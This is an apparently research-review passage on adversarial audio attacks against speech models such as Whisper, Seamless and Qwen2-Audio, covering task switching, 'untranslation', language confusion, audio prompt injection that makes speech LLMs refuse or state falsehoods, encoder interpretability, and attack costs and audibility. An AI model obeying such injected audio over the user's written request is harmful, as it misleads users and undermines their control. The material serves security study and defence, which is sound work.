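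Liu, Wu and colleagues also generated music that contains no speech but that Seamless translates as a chosen phrase. This worked for all ten phrases they tried on M4T v2. The perturbations and the music also worked on NVIDIA's Canary.

The two kinds of attack harm users differently. Wu and colleagues argue that untranslated output makes a translator completely unusable. This is true for someone who can't read the source language, but that person can see that something has gone wrong and can paste the text into another translator. Someone who reads a fluent insult in their own language has no such warning and may blame the speaker.

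## Do speech models that take written instructions have the same weakness?

A speech LLM is a large language model joined to a speech encoder. Its user writes the task as a sentence, such as "Translate this speech into French", so there is no task token for an attacker to override. Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short sound could override the written instruction. They used one to make Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, transcribe English speech when the prompt asked for a French translation.

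### From task tokens to written prompts

Alibaba's first model of this kind, described in *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu et al., 2023), still used tokens. It extended Whisper's decoder prefix to cover more than 30 tasks, including describing music and recognising emotions. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu et al., 2024) reports that replacing those tokens with ordinary sentences made the model better at following instructions and generalising.

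| Model | What sets the task | What sets the language of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | task token | language token for transcripts; translations are always in English |
| Seamless | language token | the same language token |
| Qwen-Audio | task token | a second language token, separate from the one for the language spoken |
| Qwen2-Audio | written prompt | written prompt |

Qwen2-Audio's encoder was initialized from the encoder of Whisper large-v3. An extra layer halves the number of vectors, so each one covers about 40 milliseconds and a three-second clip gives 75. Whisper's decoder receives the audio through separate cross-attention layers, whereas the language model in a speech LLM like Qwen2-Audio processes the audio vectors and the prompt's word vectors together. The probability of its answer follows Whisper's formula, with the prompt in place of the prefix. That formula doesn't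 give the prompt priority over the audio, so any priority has to come from training.

Qwen2-Audio was also trained to follow spoken instructions, so users can type or speak a command without switching modes. In one example from Chu and colleagues, a recording contains the sound of typing, followed by someone asking "What is this sound?", and the model is supposed to answer that it is a keyboard. Whisper would only transcribe the question. Qwen2-Audio has to distinguish the commands in a recording from the material to work on, and an attacker may be able to exploit that.

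### How much influence a written prompt has

When text and audio disagree, audio-language models usually follow the text. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) asked these models questions about recordings and gave them text that contradicted the recordings. The models' answers matched the text 80.3% of the time. With the text removed, the models answered 76.6% of the same questions correctly, so they could usually get the answer from the audio.

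That test was about facts, but models also follow spoken instructions less often than written ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) planted unauthorised commands in documents and gave them to two models, first as text and then as synthesised speech. GPT-Audio Mini followed 27.3% of the commands as text and 1.3% as speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to developers teaching models to follow instructions almost entirely through text. An attacker who said "transcribe this in English" before a recording would therefore probably fail often, although nobody seems to have tried this on Qwen2-Audio.

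Prompts have a looser hold on the output language. Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are you speaking my languages?*, tested a speech recogniser that Google DeepMind had built on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They named either the right language or a wrong one in the prompt and counted the transcripts that contained characters from an unexpected script. These are the results for one-word English clips:

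| Wording of the prompt | Right language named | Wrong language named |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the speech in this language | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| The speaker knows this language | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| The speech may mix this language with others | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Only the first wording is much like Whisper's language token, and even with that wording, more than three-quarters of the transcripts stayed in the expected script. The count misses some errors because Kim and colleagues always accepted Latin letters, so English speech transcribed as Spanish would hardly ever be counted as an error.

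The third wording was the safest overall but could still do harm. When the prompt named Korean but the speech was Japanese, 40.8% of transcripts contained unexpected characters, and the character error rate rose from 12.6% to 35.5%. In Peng and colleagues' test, the wrong language token pushed Whisper's error rate above 90%, though for different languages. A written prompt seems to let the audio influence the output more. This protects users who name the wrong language, but it may also make attacks through the audio easier.

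### English transcripts in place of French translations

Ma and colleagues took the approach that had made Whisper translate when set to transcribe, and used it to try to make a model transcribe when asked to translate. They placed a 3.2-second sound before English speech and trained the sound to make the English transcript as likely as possible when the prompt asked for French.

The sound has 51,200 samples and spans about 80 of the model's audio vectors. Ma and colleagues trained it on about five hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech and tested it on 2,939 other clips by 90 speakers. Training took 80 passes over the data and about 31 hours on one data-centre GPU.

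With the sound added and the French prompt unchanged, P(en) was 96.0% and the WER against the English transcripts was 6.3%. When the prompt asked for a transcript directly, the WER was 5.2%. The attack therefore added about one error per hundred words, and its output would pass for an ordinary transcript.

The next table shows a version of the attack that Ma and colleagues trained on the model's own transcripts instead of human ones. They ran it with no amplitude limit and again with each sample's amplitude limited to 0.02, the same limit Raina and Gales used for their weakest sound against Whisper. They did not use the Chinese prompt in training.

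| Prompt | Amplitude limit | WER | P(en) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | none | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| Translate into French | 0.02 | 7.9% | 95.7% |
| Translate into Chinese | none | 7.1% | 96.2% |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.02 | 7.6% | 95.5% |

The sound worked equally well with the Chinese prompt, so its effect doesn't depend on the word "French". The text classifier gave French a probability of only 0.8% under the French prompt with no amplitude limit. Most of the missing 3.6% went to languages nobody had asked for, probably because the classifier misjudged some short English outputs.

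Limiting the amplitude made almost no difference on Qwen2-Audio. On Whisper, a sound with the same limit switched only 43% of French clips to English, but it lasted 0.64 seconds, a fifth as long as the sound used on Qwen2-Audio. This suggests that an attacker can compensate for a quieter sound by making it longer. Because the lengths differed, the comparison doesn't show that Qwen2-Audio is more vulnerable than Whisper.

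### Did the sound change the task or the language?

For English speech, "write in English" and "transcribe" produce the same text. The attacks on Whisper and Seamless left a similar ambiguity. Ma and colleagues did more to resolve it by testing their sounds on a third task, identifying the speaker's gender.

Suppose the prompt asks for the gender of a female speaker and for an answer in French. The reply shows what the sound has changed:

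| Reply | What the sound changed |
|---|---|
| "Femme" | nothing |
| "Female" | the language |
| an English transcript of the speech | the task, and the language with it |

Ma and colleagues compared sounds trained on the model's own transcripts with sounds trained on human ones. One kind mostly changed the language of the reply and kept the task, so the model still identified the gender, but in English. The other kind often replaced the task.

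Both results are possible because a sound that only forces English and a sound that forces transcription both produce the right text under a translation prompt, so both achieve a low training loss. A modest difference in the target texts was evidently enough to determine which result occurred. A success rate on the original task therefore doesn't show what a sound will do under a different prompt, and an attacker who wants a reliable change of task would need to train with several prompts.

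The language part of the prompt was also weak to begin with. With no added sound, P(en) averaged 17.8% when Ma and colleagues asked for the gender in French and 12.9% when they asked for it in Chinese. Answers to this question can be very short, which makes the classifier less reliable, but the model probably ignored the requested language fairly often. If so, a sound that switches the reply to English strengthens an existing tendency.

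### Silencing one language and sparing another

Ma and colleagues also trained sounds to make the model write nothing for speech in one language but transcribe speech in another as usual. One of these sounds suppressed the transcripts of 85.4% of English clips and no French clips.

That sound had no amplitude limit. With a limit of 0.02, the attack was much weaker for English, and the results varied widely between languages. The clips came from FLEURS. Error rates for Chinese are per character.

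| Language to silence | Language to spare | Silenced, first language | Silenced, second language | Error rate in the second language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 21.6% | 0% | 10.3%, 14.0% |
| French | English | 32.5% | 0% | 5.6%, 7.7% |
| English | Chinese | 18.1% | 0% | 9.9%, 10.8% |
| Chinese | English | 63.7% | 0% | 5.6%, 7.1% |

None of the four sounds silenced any clips in the language it was meant to spare, though all four made the transcripts of those clips slightly worse. Chinese was the easiest to silence and English the hardest. Muting speech without sparing a language needs much less power. With the same amplitude limit, one such sound silenced 98.3% of LibriSpeech clips.

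In the French attack, the sounds also often damaged the transcripts of clips they failed to silence. Qwen2-Audio replaced 20 of every 100 words with wrong ones, compared with 6.8 normally. Silenced clips have no substitutions, so the rate in the remaining two-thirds must have been about 30 per 100. The model transcribed the English clips that weren't silenced almost normally.

The selectivity shows that the audio vectors differ between English and French in a way that an attacker can exploit with a fixed sound. The encoder processes the sound and the speech together, so the vectors for the sound may depend on the language of the speech that follows. Alternatively, those vectors may stay much the same, and the language model may combine them with the vectors for the speech. In either case, the language model receives information about the language from the audio vectors, although no token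 or prompt supplies it.

This is unsurprising, since the model must somehow tell French from English to transcribe it. The new finding is that an attacker can make the attack depend on the language of the speech. An operator who checked the system only in French would see at most a few extra errors.

It is less certain that the sounds respond to language itself. The English and French clips in FLEURS have different speakers, and probably different microphones and rooms. Ma and colleagues also trained sounds that select by the speaker's gender, and one with the 0.02 limit silenced 68.4% of male speakers and no female ones. A sound can evidently respond to qualities of the audio unrelated to the words, so it might also respond to recording conditions. Testing the sounds on recordings of bilingual speakers who use the same microphone for both languages would settle the question.

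### Is transcription what the model does by default?

Ma and colleagues demonstrated the change of task on one model and in one direction, towards transcription. That direction may be easier than others, because if a speech LLM tends to transcribe whenever its instructions have little influence, the sound only has to weaken the prompt, not supply a new task.

Some speech LLMs behave like this without any attack. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) describes "prompt overfitting", in which a model trained only to transcribe keeps transcribing when the prompt asks for a translation or an answer to a question. Qwen2-Audio was trained on many tasks and translates well when asked, so it doesn't have the problem in this extreme form, but it may still have a milder version.

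Yadav and colleagues attribute the problem to the audio vectors. A language model learns to follow instructions with word vectors as input, and a speech encoder can produce vectors unlike any of those. They trained an encoder to keep its vectors close to the language model's word vectors and to produce roughly one per text token. Although they trained the encoder only on English transcription, the combined model could translate speech into German and Chinese almost as well as a system that transcribes the speech first and then passes the text to the language model.

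If they are right, an adversarial sound could work by pushing the audio vectors even further from the inputs the language model learned to handle, so that the prompt loses its influence. The gender test fits this only partly. A prompt with no influence should lead to a transcript, but with one kind of sound the model still identified the speaker's gender, and only the language of its answer changed. The instruction to answer in French may have been the first to lose its effect, since the model often ignored it anyway.

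A sound that makes Qwen2-Audio translate into French when the prompt asks for a transcript would be much stronger evidence of control, because neither translation nor French is a likely default. The attack on Whisper is more convincing in this respect because it moved the model away from transcription. Testing random noise would also be useful. If noise alone sometimes made the model transcribe, that share of the attack's success would be due more to a fragile prompt than to the design of the sound.

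### Attacks on newer models

No later study appears to have tried to switch another speech LLM between transcription and translation, or to change its output language. Later research has studied attacks with other goals.

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict what a speaker would say next, so that an attacker's program could prepare a perturbation before the words were spoken. This raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, an older speech recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6%. Wav2Vec 2.0 only transcribes and takes no prompt, so the result doesn't show whether such an attack can change which task a model performs.

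*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes a universal perturbation designed to make Qwen2-Audio transcribe any recording as one fixed phrase. Averaged over three collections of speech, it succeeded 72.8% to 92.6% of the time, depending on the phrase. The model was still transcribing, so this is not a change of task. But the attack needed gradients only from the encoder and never used the language model's weights. Companies often combine an open encoder with a secret language model, and keeping the language model secret may not protect them.

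*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that audio can override a written prompt. The researchers altered recordings so that 13 speech LLMs, including Qwen2-Audio, would ignore the user's request and do something else, such as refuse to help or state a falsehood. Because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, they trained each recording with 100 different instructions and tested it with 100 new ones. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

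SpeechGPT was the exception. Attacks on it succeeded 15% to 42% of the time on the stricter measure of whether the model actually misbehaved. It converts audio into sound tokens from a vocabulary of only 1,000 before passing them to the language model. Chen and colleagues think this leaves the attacker too few options. Two other models that use sound tokens, with vocabularies of more than 16,300, were about as vulnerable as the rest.

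Chen and colleagues also looked at the language model's attention weights. The altered audio received more weight when an attack succeeded, but the weight had shifted to the user's words when the attack failed on a new instruction. They added a loss term that rewards attention to the audio, and the attack then worked with more instructions. Wu and colleagues had used a similar idea against Seamless, reducing the attention on the language token.

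These results make it likely that other speech LLMs share Qwen2-Audio's weakness, but they don't establish it. Chen and colleagues' recordings make a model give a reply the attacker wrote in advance, whereas changing the task requires different output for every recording. Their attack must also be computed separately for each recording, while Ma and colleagues' sound works on speech that wasn't used to train it. Nobody has yet shown a single sound that changes the task across many recordings, many prompts and several models.

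## Where in the network does the choice of language lie?

Attack studies mostly measure how a model's output changes when its audio changes, which leaves open where in the network the choice of language happens. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026) directly edited the encoder's vectors in Whisper large-v3. By editing about 1% of those vectors' dimensions, they could change both the language Whisper detected and the language of the transcript. But when they gave the decoder the correct language token, the edit did almost no harm. This is surprising, because several attacks have succeeded even against a correct setting.

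### A subspace built from 16 average vectors

Yanuka and colleagues used 1,000 recordings in each of 16 languages. At each block of the encoder, they averaged the vectors for each language to get its centroid. Just as three points always lie on a two-dimensional plane, the differences among 16 centroids fit into 15 directions, which form the language subspace. Each encoder vector in large-v3 has 1,280 numbers, so the subspace takes up 1.2% of the dimensions.

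The raw differences between centroids can mislead. Suppose French and English differ by 2 on average along one direction, but vectors within each language vary by 10 along it because it mostly tracks loudness. Along another direction the languages differ by only 1, but vectors within each language vary by 0.5. That direction separates the languages much better. Yanuka and colleagues therefore rescaled each direction by the variation within languages, so that these two differences would count as 0.2 and 2. If Σ is the covariance of the vectors within a language and the columns of *V* are the 15 directions after rescaling, the part of a vector *h* that lies in the language subspace is

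$$\text{proj}(h) = \Sigma^{1/2}\, V V^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1/2}\, h$$

Such a subspace could separate microphones or reading styles instead of languages if each language's recordings came from a different source. Yanuka and colleagues checked for this in two phoneme recognisers, models that transcribe speech as a sequence of sounds. They trained a classifier to identify the language from the vectors and tested it on a collection of recordings left out of training. Its accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point for one recogniser and 7 for the other, so most of what it picked up was language. They didn't check Whisper.

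### Replacing one language with another

The edit removes a vector's own part in the language subspace and puts in that of another language's centroid. If *c<sub>B</sub>* is the centroid of the target language *B*, each vector becomes

$$h \leftarrow h - \text{proj}(h) + \text{proj}(c_B)$$

As a toy example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the French centroid is (3, 1) and the English one is (−3, 1). The centroids differ only in the first number, so the language subspace is the horizontal axis, and the projection keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. For a French vector (2.5, 4), the edit towards English gives (2.5, 4) − (2.5, 0) + (−3, 0) = (−3, 4). The table shows the same edit for three moments of a French clip.

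| Moment in the clip | Original vector | Edited vector |
|---|---|---|
| "Le" | (2.5, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| "train" | (3.4, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| "part" | (1.6, 0.5) | (−3, 0.5) |

The edit sets the first number to its average value for English speech at every moment of the clip. It leaves the second number, which in this example holds everything else about the sound, unchanged.

Yanuka and colleagues made this edit to every vector that covered some audio, in each of the last 11 of the encoder's 32 blocks. They repeated it because, in the phoneme recognisers, editing any single block had at most 75% of the full effect, which suggests that later blocks recompute the language from the rest of the vector.

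### How Whisper responded

The test used 2,345 recordings in 14 of the 16 languages, since Whisper has no token for Kinyarwanda or Zulu. Each recording had a spoken language, a target language and an unrelated third language. Before the edit, Whisper gave the spoken language a probability of 0.963 on average. The table shows how the probabilities changed, along with a text classifier's confidence that the transcript was in the target language.

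| Edit | Spoken language's token | Target language's token | Transcript in target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the target language | −0.45 | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Towards the third language | −0.45 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Towards the average of all 16 languages | −0.28 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same-sized change in 15 random directions | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random edit had almost no effect, so the result depends on which directions change and not just on how much the vectors change. The edit towards a third language lowered the probability of the spoken language just as much, but it raised the probability of that third language (by 0.19) instead of the target. The position within the subspace therefore affects which language Whisper detects.

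After the edit towards the target, Whisper picked the target language for 28% of the recordings and wrote those transcripts in it. Some were translations, and others spelled out the original words in the target language's script. Peng and colleagues had seen similar translations when they set the wrong token by hand.

In the other 72% of recordings, Whisper kept the spoken language or picked a third one. The spoken language lost 0.45 on average, and the target gained less than half of that. The encoder may still have a lot of control over the choice, because the edit doesn't use gradients and moves every vector to the same average position, which no real speech would do. Some information about the spoken language probably remains outside the 15 directions. A search for the most effective change to the vectors would almost certainly do better.

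The language confusion attack by Olivier and Raj is such a search, made through the audio and aimed at the same language token.

### The correct token prevents almost all the damage

Yanuka and colleagues edited the vectors towards the target again, but gave the decoder the token for the language actually spoken. The transcripts stayed in that language, and the character error rate rose by only 2 percentage points. Even if all the extra errors fell in the 28% of recordings where Whisper would have picked the target, the rate for those recordings would have risen by about 7 points. The edited vectors evidently still contain nearly everything the decoder needs to transcribe the words correctly.

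Their tests on recordings in two languages also suggest that most of the harm comes from the choice of a single token. They joined clips in different languages and trained a classifier to identify the language from the encoder's vectors. On average, the classifier gave the correct language a score of 0.88 out of 1 for each half, so the encoder mostly kept the two languages apart. But the decoder can pick only one language, and in 218 of 286 joined clips it wrote nothing for the half in the other language.

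In ordinary use, the encoder estimates the language, and its estimate can vary over the clip. The decoder's first step reduces that estimate to one token, which determines the language of the transcript.

### Why did a correct setting fail to stop the attacks?

The untranslation attack conflicts most clearly with this account. Wu and colleagues set Seamless's language token to German, and the model still wrote English for 93% of English recordings. Ma and colleagues overrode a written prompt on Qwen2-Audio with similar success. Raina and Gales made Whisper write English even though the prefix contained "transcribe", but this may not conflict with the account if the software detected the language from the altered audio.

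Part of the explanation may be that the attackers had an easier goal. In the test by Yanuka and colleagues, the sounds and words of the recording still matched the correct token, and only the 15 edited directions pointed to another language. In the untranslation attack, the recording was in English and the attacker wanted English, so only the token worked against the attack. Keeping a model in the language spoken is probably much easier than making it translate into a language that conflicts with the audio.

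This can't explain Raina and Gales's result if the French token was in place, because their sound moved the output away from the language spoken. Three other explanations could apply to all the attacks.

**A stronger push in the same directions.** The edit moves vectors to where the target language normally lies, whereas an optimised sound could push them well beyond. A simple way to test this is to multiply the edit by a factor *s*:

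$$h \leftarrow h + s\,\big(\text{proj}(c_B) - \text{proj}(h)\big)$$

The published edit has *s* = 1. In the toy example, *s* = 2 would move the first number for "Le" from 2.5 to −8.5 instead of −3. If the transcript stopped being in the correct language at some higher *s*, strength alone could explain the attacks. The small rise in errors at *s* = 1 doesn't suggest this, but it doesn't rule it out. Since Raina and Gales's sound switched each clip completely or not at all, an edit just short of the necessary strength might look harmless.

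The attack may work through changes outside the language subspace. The edit leaves 1,265 of the 1,280 dimensions unchanged, while an attacker can use all of them. This explanation fits the task-switching attack particularly well. The encoder never receives the task token, so its vectors for a French clip are identical whether the decoder is about to transcribe or translate. A subspace built from ordinary speech therefore can't contain a direction that represents the task. If the adversarial sound changes the task and not just the language, it probably does so through other directions.

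The sound also has encoder vectors of its own, whereas the edit only changed vectors that were already there.

Wu and colleagues note that a language token guides the decoder only through attention, which doesn't guarantee the output language. They designed a distraction loss to reduce attention to that token, but the attack usually worked without this loss. An attack could still reduce that attention as a side effect, and Chen and colleagues saw a similar shift in attention towards the audio in speech LLMs.

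These explanations can overlap. A change outside the language subspace could be exactly what makes the decoder give less weight to the prefix.

### What else the encoder's vectors contain

Several other studies have found that the encoder's late blocks encode much more than sounds and language, so an attack could plausibly work through changes outside the language subspace.

Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, tested whether sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors in different languages. They took a recording in English, French or German and searched for the same sentence among recordings in Mandarin or Japanese, or the reverse, comparing only the vectors. They excluded sentences containing names or loanwords, which sound alike in many languages and could reveal the match, leaving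 67 to 108 sentences per language pair. In the final layers of Whisper large-v2, the matching sentence still ranked first far more often than chance.

They also compared two smaller models built on Whisper's design, only one of which had been trained to translate. That model was much better at matching sentences in its final layers. The other was weaker but still above chance, so transcription training alone seems to produce a little shared meaning.

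The encoder's last layers can also bias Whisper's output for an unfamiliar language towards a familiar one. Shim and colleagues cut the character error rate on Javanese from 41.3% to 36.1% by giving the decoder the vectors from layer 29 of 32. In one example they show, the transcript contains many more Indonesian words when the full encoder is used. Using an earlier layer reduced character errors in five of the seven languages they tried. This fits with Yanuka and colleagues' success in the last third of the encoder, although the two groups used different versions of Whisper.

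The shared meaning may lean towards English. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) took the audio vectors that speech LLMs pass to their language models and looked up the closest entry to each in the language model's vocabulary. In two models with Whisper encoders, SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, many of these entries were English words with a related meaning. In one French sentence, the closest entry to "mardi" (Tuesday) was "Sunday", which is related in meaning but not in sound. In SALMONN, over 90% of the entries were English for every language they tested. Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese entries.

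Phi-4-Multimodal's closest entries were also mostly English, but they tended to match the sound, such as "ari" for the French word "mari" (husband). Its encoder had learned only to transcribe, and Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suspect that the models differ because Whisper was also trained to translate. Their method could interpret at most half of the words, so these results are incomplete.

If Whisper's encoder already places French speech close to its English meaning, the decoder has little left to do to translate it. An added sound could then make the decoder write in English without making the speech any less recognizable as French. This would help explain why Raina and Gales needed only a short sound to get whole translations.

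An attacker could also use properties unrelated to language or meaning. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear classifiers on the encoder of Whisper large-v3. The best classifiers reached 94.6% accuracy in identifying the speaker's gender, 90% in telling clean recordings from difficult ones, and 97% in distinguishing four English accents. They performed best on layers between 22 and 27, so this information is in the same blocks that Yanuka and colleagues edited. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that the decoder uses the information. The edit is stronger evidence about language because it changed the output.

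Glazer and colleagues also found that the encoder uses context. They gave Whisper 700 synthetic recordings in which a surprising word replaced an expected, similar-sounding one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them, and part of this bias arose in the encoder. One stretch of audio can therefore affect how the encoder represents another. A sound placed before the speech must have this effect to alter the speech's own vectors.

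### Where the decoder uses language

An attack could also take effect later, in the decoder. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) searched Seamless M4T v2 for the neurons (single numbers in the model's internal vectors) that best distinguish one output language from the others. They made separate lists for different steps of the output, such as the first, sixth and eleventh tokens. They then fixed the top 2,000 neurons at values typical of another language while the model transcribed speech. All the speech came from a single synthetic voice, so differences between speakers or microphones can't explain the results.

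The table shows how much of the output was in the other language's type of script for each step at which the neurons were identified.

| Speech | Pushed towards | Neurons from step 1 | Neurons from step 6 | Neurons from step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Japanese | 0% | 61% | 83% |
| German | Chinese | 0% | 75% | 86% |
| Chinese | German | 1% | 92% | 96% |
| Japanese | French | 0% | 34% | 44% |

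Editing random neurons had practically no effect. The measure doesn't distinguish Japanese from Chinese or French from German, but Nakai and colleagues read a sample of the German and Chinese outputs, with only around ten per setting. When the edit used neurons from the later steps, over 80% of the words in the speech outputs were in the target language and had the right meaning. The edit also caused about half of these outputs to become repetitive.

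Seamless transcribes German when its language token is set to German, so that token was presumably in place while the model wrote Chinese. If so, a change in the decoder downstream of the token can override it. The edit acted directly on the decoder, and nobody has shown that an attacker's audio changes the same neurons. The audio could in principle reach them, because every decoder block takes in the encoder's vectors.

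It is less clear why neurons from the first step had no effect. At that point the decoder has written nothing, so neurons that track the language of the text so far would have little to respond to. This would fit the idea that the decoder tends to continue in the language it has started. But the first words don't always determine the language of the rest. When Nakai and colleagues applied the same edit while the model repeated a written German sentence, the output changed to Chinese partway through and then back to German, more than once.

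Nakai and colleagues also looked at where the decoder represents the language of the input. At the first step, the neurons most informative about language were mainly in self-attention, which draws on the tokens already in place. By the eleventh step, they were mainly in cross-attention, which draws on the encoder's vectors. The researchers interpret this as a shift from relying on the encoder to relying on context, which is puzzling because cross-attention is the part that reads the encoder. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the audio still supplies information about language well into the sentence, which would give an attack many chances to override the token.

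Qwen2-Audio seems to be organised differently. Nakai and colleagues found that 45% to 47% of its most informative neurons for input language were the same for speech and text, compared with 5% to 7% in Seamless. This overlap might make it easier for a sound to interfere with a written prompt, but they didn't test that.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test is to measure whether an attack moves the encoder's vectors along the language subspace. Let Δ*h* be the difference between a vector for the altered recording and the corresponding vector for the original. After the same rescaling as before, the share of the change that lies in the subspace is

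$$r = \frac{\|V^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta h\|^2}{\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta h\|^2}$$

A change in a random direction would give about 15/1,280, or 1.2%. If the share were much higher and the vectors moved towards the target language's centroid, that would mean the attack and the edit use the same directions. When a sound is placed before the speech, the result should be compared with the same clip preceded by an equal length of silence, so that the vectors line up.

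A high share wouldn't prove that the movement causes the attack's success. The next step would therefore be to fix the correct language token, run the attack, and put each vector's part in the language subspace back to its value for the original recording:

$$h_{\text{attack}} \leftarrow h_{\text{attack}} - \text{proj}(h_{\text{attack}}) + \text{proj}(h_{\text{original}})$$

If the attack then fails, it works through the language subspace and is stronger than the edit. If it still succeeds, it must use other directions. Recording the decoder's attention to the prefix in the same runs would show whether that attention falls when an attack succeeds.

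No published study appears to have done any of this with an attack on the choice of language or task. Yanuka and colleagues didn't test adversarial audio, and the attack papers on Whisper didn't examine the language subspace. The work should be feasible with the altered recordings Olivier released. One obstacle is that Yanuka and colleagues studied large-v3, whereas the attacks by Olivier and Raj and by Raina and Gales targeted the medium-sized model. Someone would have to rebuild the subspace for the medium model or train new attacks on large-v3.

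## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

No published study appears to have attacked the choice of language or task in a working product. Researchers have mostly altered audio files and run open models on them. Wu and colleagues also played their untranslation sound through a loudspeaker, but it failed more than half the time, even at its loudest.

### The attacks compared

Every attack in the table needed white-box access. The results can't be used to rank the attacks because the measures differ. The table gives word error rates for language confusion and roughly the share of outputs in the attacker's chosen language for the rest.

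| Attack | Model | Made for | Where the sound goes | Size | Needs automatic language detection? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language confusion | Whisper medium | one recording | mixed into the speech | 45 dB SNR | yes | WER up 16 to 60 points in English and Italian, above 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian |
| Language confusion | Whisper medium | any recording | mixed into the speech | about 40 dB SNR | yes | WER up 20 to 40 points |
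| Task switching, weak | Whisper medium | any recording in one language | before the speech | 0.64 s, limit 0.02 | unclear | 43% (French) |
| Task switching, strong | Whisper medium | any recording in one language | before the speech | 5.12 s, limit 2.0 | unclear | 95% to 98% (four languages) |
| Untranslation | Seamless M4T v2, Seamless Expressive | one recording | mixed into the speech | music at 0.1, altered by up to 0.01 | no | 93%, 96% |
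| Untranslation | Seamless | any recording | after the speech | 1 s, noise at 0.1, altered by up to 0.3 | no | 73% to 90% |
| Transcription instead of translation | Qwen2-Audio | any recording | before the speech | 3.2 s, limit 0.02 | no | 96% |

The sounds that suit live speech come before or after it, so no speech covers them.

### What a listener would hear

A limit on each sample is a poor guide to how audible a perturbation is. Xie and colleagues point out that the ear responds to a sound's energy, and that speech can mask a fairly large perturbation. The next table converts the limits into levels relative to speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1. Except in the language confusion row, these levels are upper bounds, which a perturbation would reach only if every sample were at its limit.

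| Added sound | Level compared with the speech | Does speech cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language confusion | 40 to 45 dB quieter | yes, except in pauses |
| Weak sound for Whisper, sound for Qwen2-Audio | at least 14 dB quieter | no |
| Music for one Seamless recording | at most about as loud | partly |
| Universal sound for Seamless | up to 12 dB louder | no |
| Strong sound for Whisper | up to 26 dB louder | no |

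Olivier and Raj call their perturbations almost imperceptible. That is probably right for most listeners, although they report no listening test.

The weak sound for Whisper is harder to judge. Raina and colleagues inspected the spectrogram of a muting sound with the same length and limit and found its energy spread fairly evenly across all frequencies, so they expect it to resemble static. In a quiet room, people would probably hear a short hiss and might take it for microphone noise. The sound for Qwen2-Audio would be a similar hiss lasting three seconds.

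The strong sound may not fit in an ordinary audio file. Whisper's loading function converts 16-bit audio to numbers between −1 and 1, according to Mintlify's *load audio*. Raina and Gales don't state their scale, but it is almost certainly this one. On the original 16-bit scale, which runs from about −32,768 to 32,768, their weak sound's limit of 0.02 would be a fiftieth of the smallest step, so the sound would be lost.

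The strong sound's peaks can reach 2.0, but an ordinary audio file can't store values above 1. To fit any higher peaks into such a file, an attacker would have to cut them off or turn down the whole recording, including the speech. Raina and Gales don't report how high the peaks went and didn't test either method, so the strong sound's success rates may not hold for ordinary files.

Wu and colleagues ran a listening test for the version of their attack made for single recordings. Thirty English speakers, aged 20 to 35, each rated the quality of ten clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Half the clips contained a perturbation, and nobody heard both versions of the same clip. The altered clips averaged 3.18 and the originals 3.62.

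Wu and colleagues consider this difference acceptable. With 150 ratings on each side, it is probably too large to be chance, so the perturbation probably made the clips sound worse. But the participants rated quality and didn't say whether they suspected tampering. Few people would be suspicious of quiet music behind a video, so listeners could hear this attack without recognizing it. The test also had no clips with unaltered music, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the music itself.

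### Through a loudspeaker

Wu and colleagues ran the loudspeaker test in a meeting room with 43 dB of background noise. Volunteers spoke English sentences at about 60 dB. When they had finished, a smartphone one metre away played the universal sound, and a voice recorder captured the result. The attack never worked with the sound at 50 dB, but it worked 10% of the time at 60 dB and 40% at 70 dB.

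The researchers don't give the number of attempts, and percentages this round could come from as few as ten at each volume. They also hadn't optimised the sound to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, and they expect a better design to survive more often. This is plausible, since others have built attacks that work over the air on older speech recognisers. However, Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear such attacks. At 70 dB, the sound in this test was 10 dB louder than the speaker's voice, and everyone in the room would have heard it.

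Olivier and Raj wrote that their attacks could not yet work over the air while people speak. The language confusion perturbation is too faint for this, because the background noise in that meeting room would be much louder. If the voice is at 60 dB, a perturbation 45 dB fainter is at 15 dB, while the noise is at 43 dB. Nobody appears to have tested the task-switching sounds for Whisper or Qwen2-Audio through a loudspeaker.

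### Computing time

All these attacks are cheap enough for one person with one graphics card.

| Attack | Time on one graphics card |
|---|---|
| Language confusion, one recording | about 23 seconds (estimate) |
| Language confusion, universal | about a day (estimate) |
| Untranslation, one recording | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Untranslation, universal | about 23 hours |
| Task switching, Whisper | unreported; 8.4 hours for the similar muting sound |
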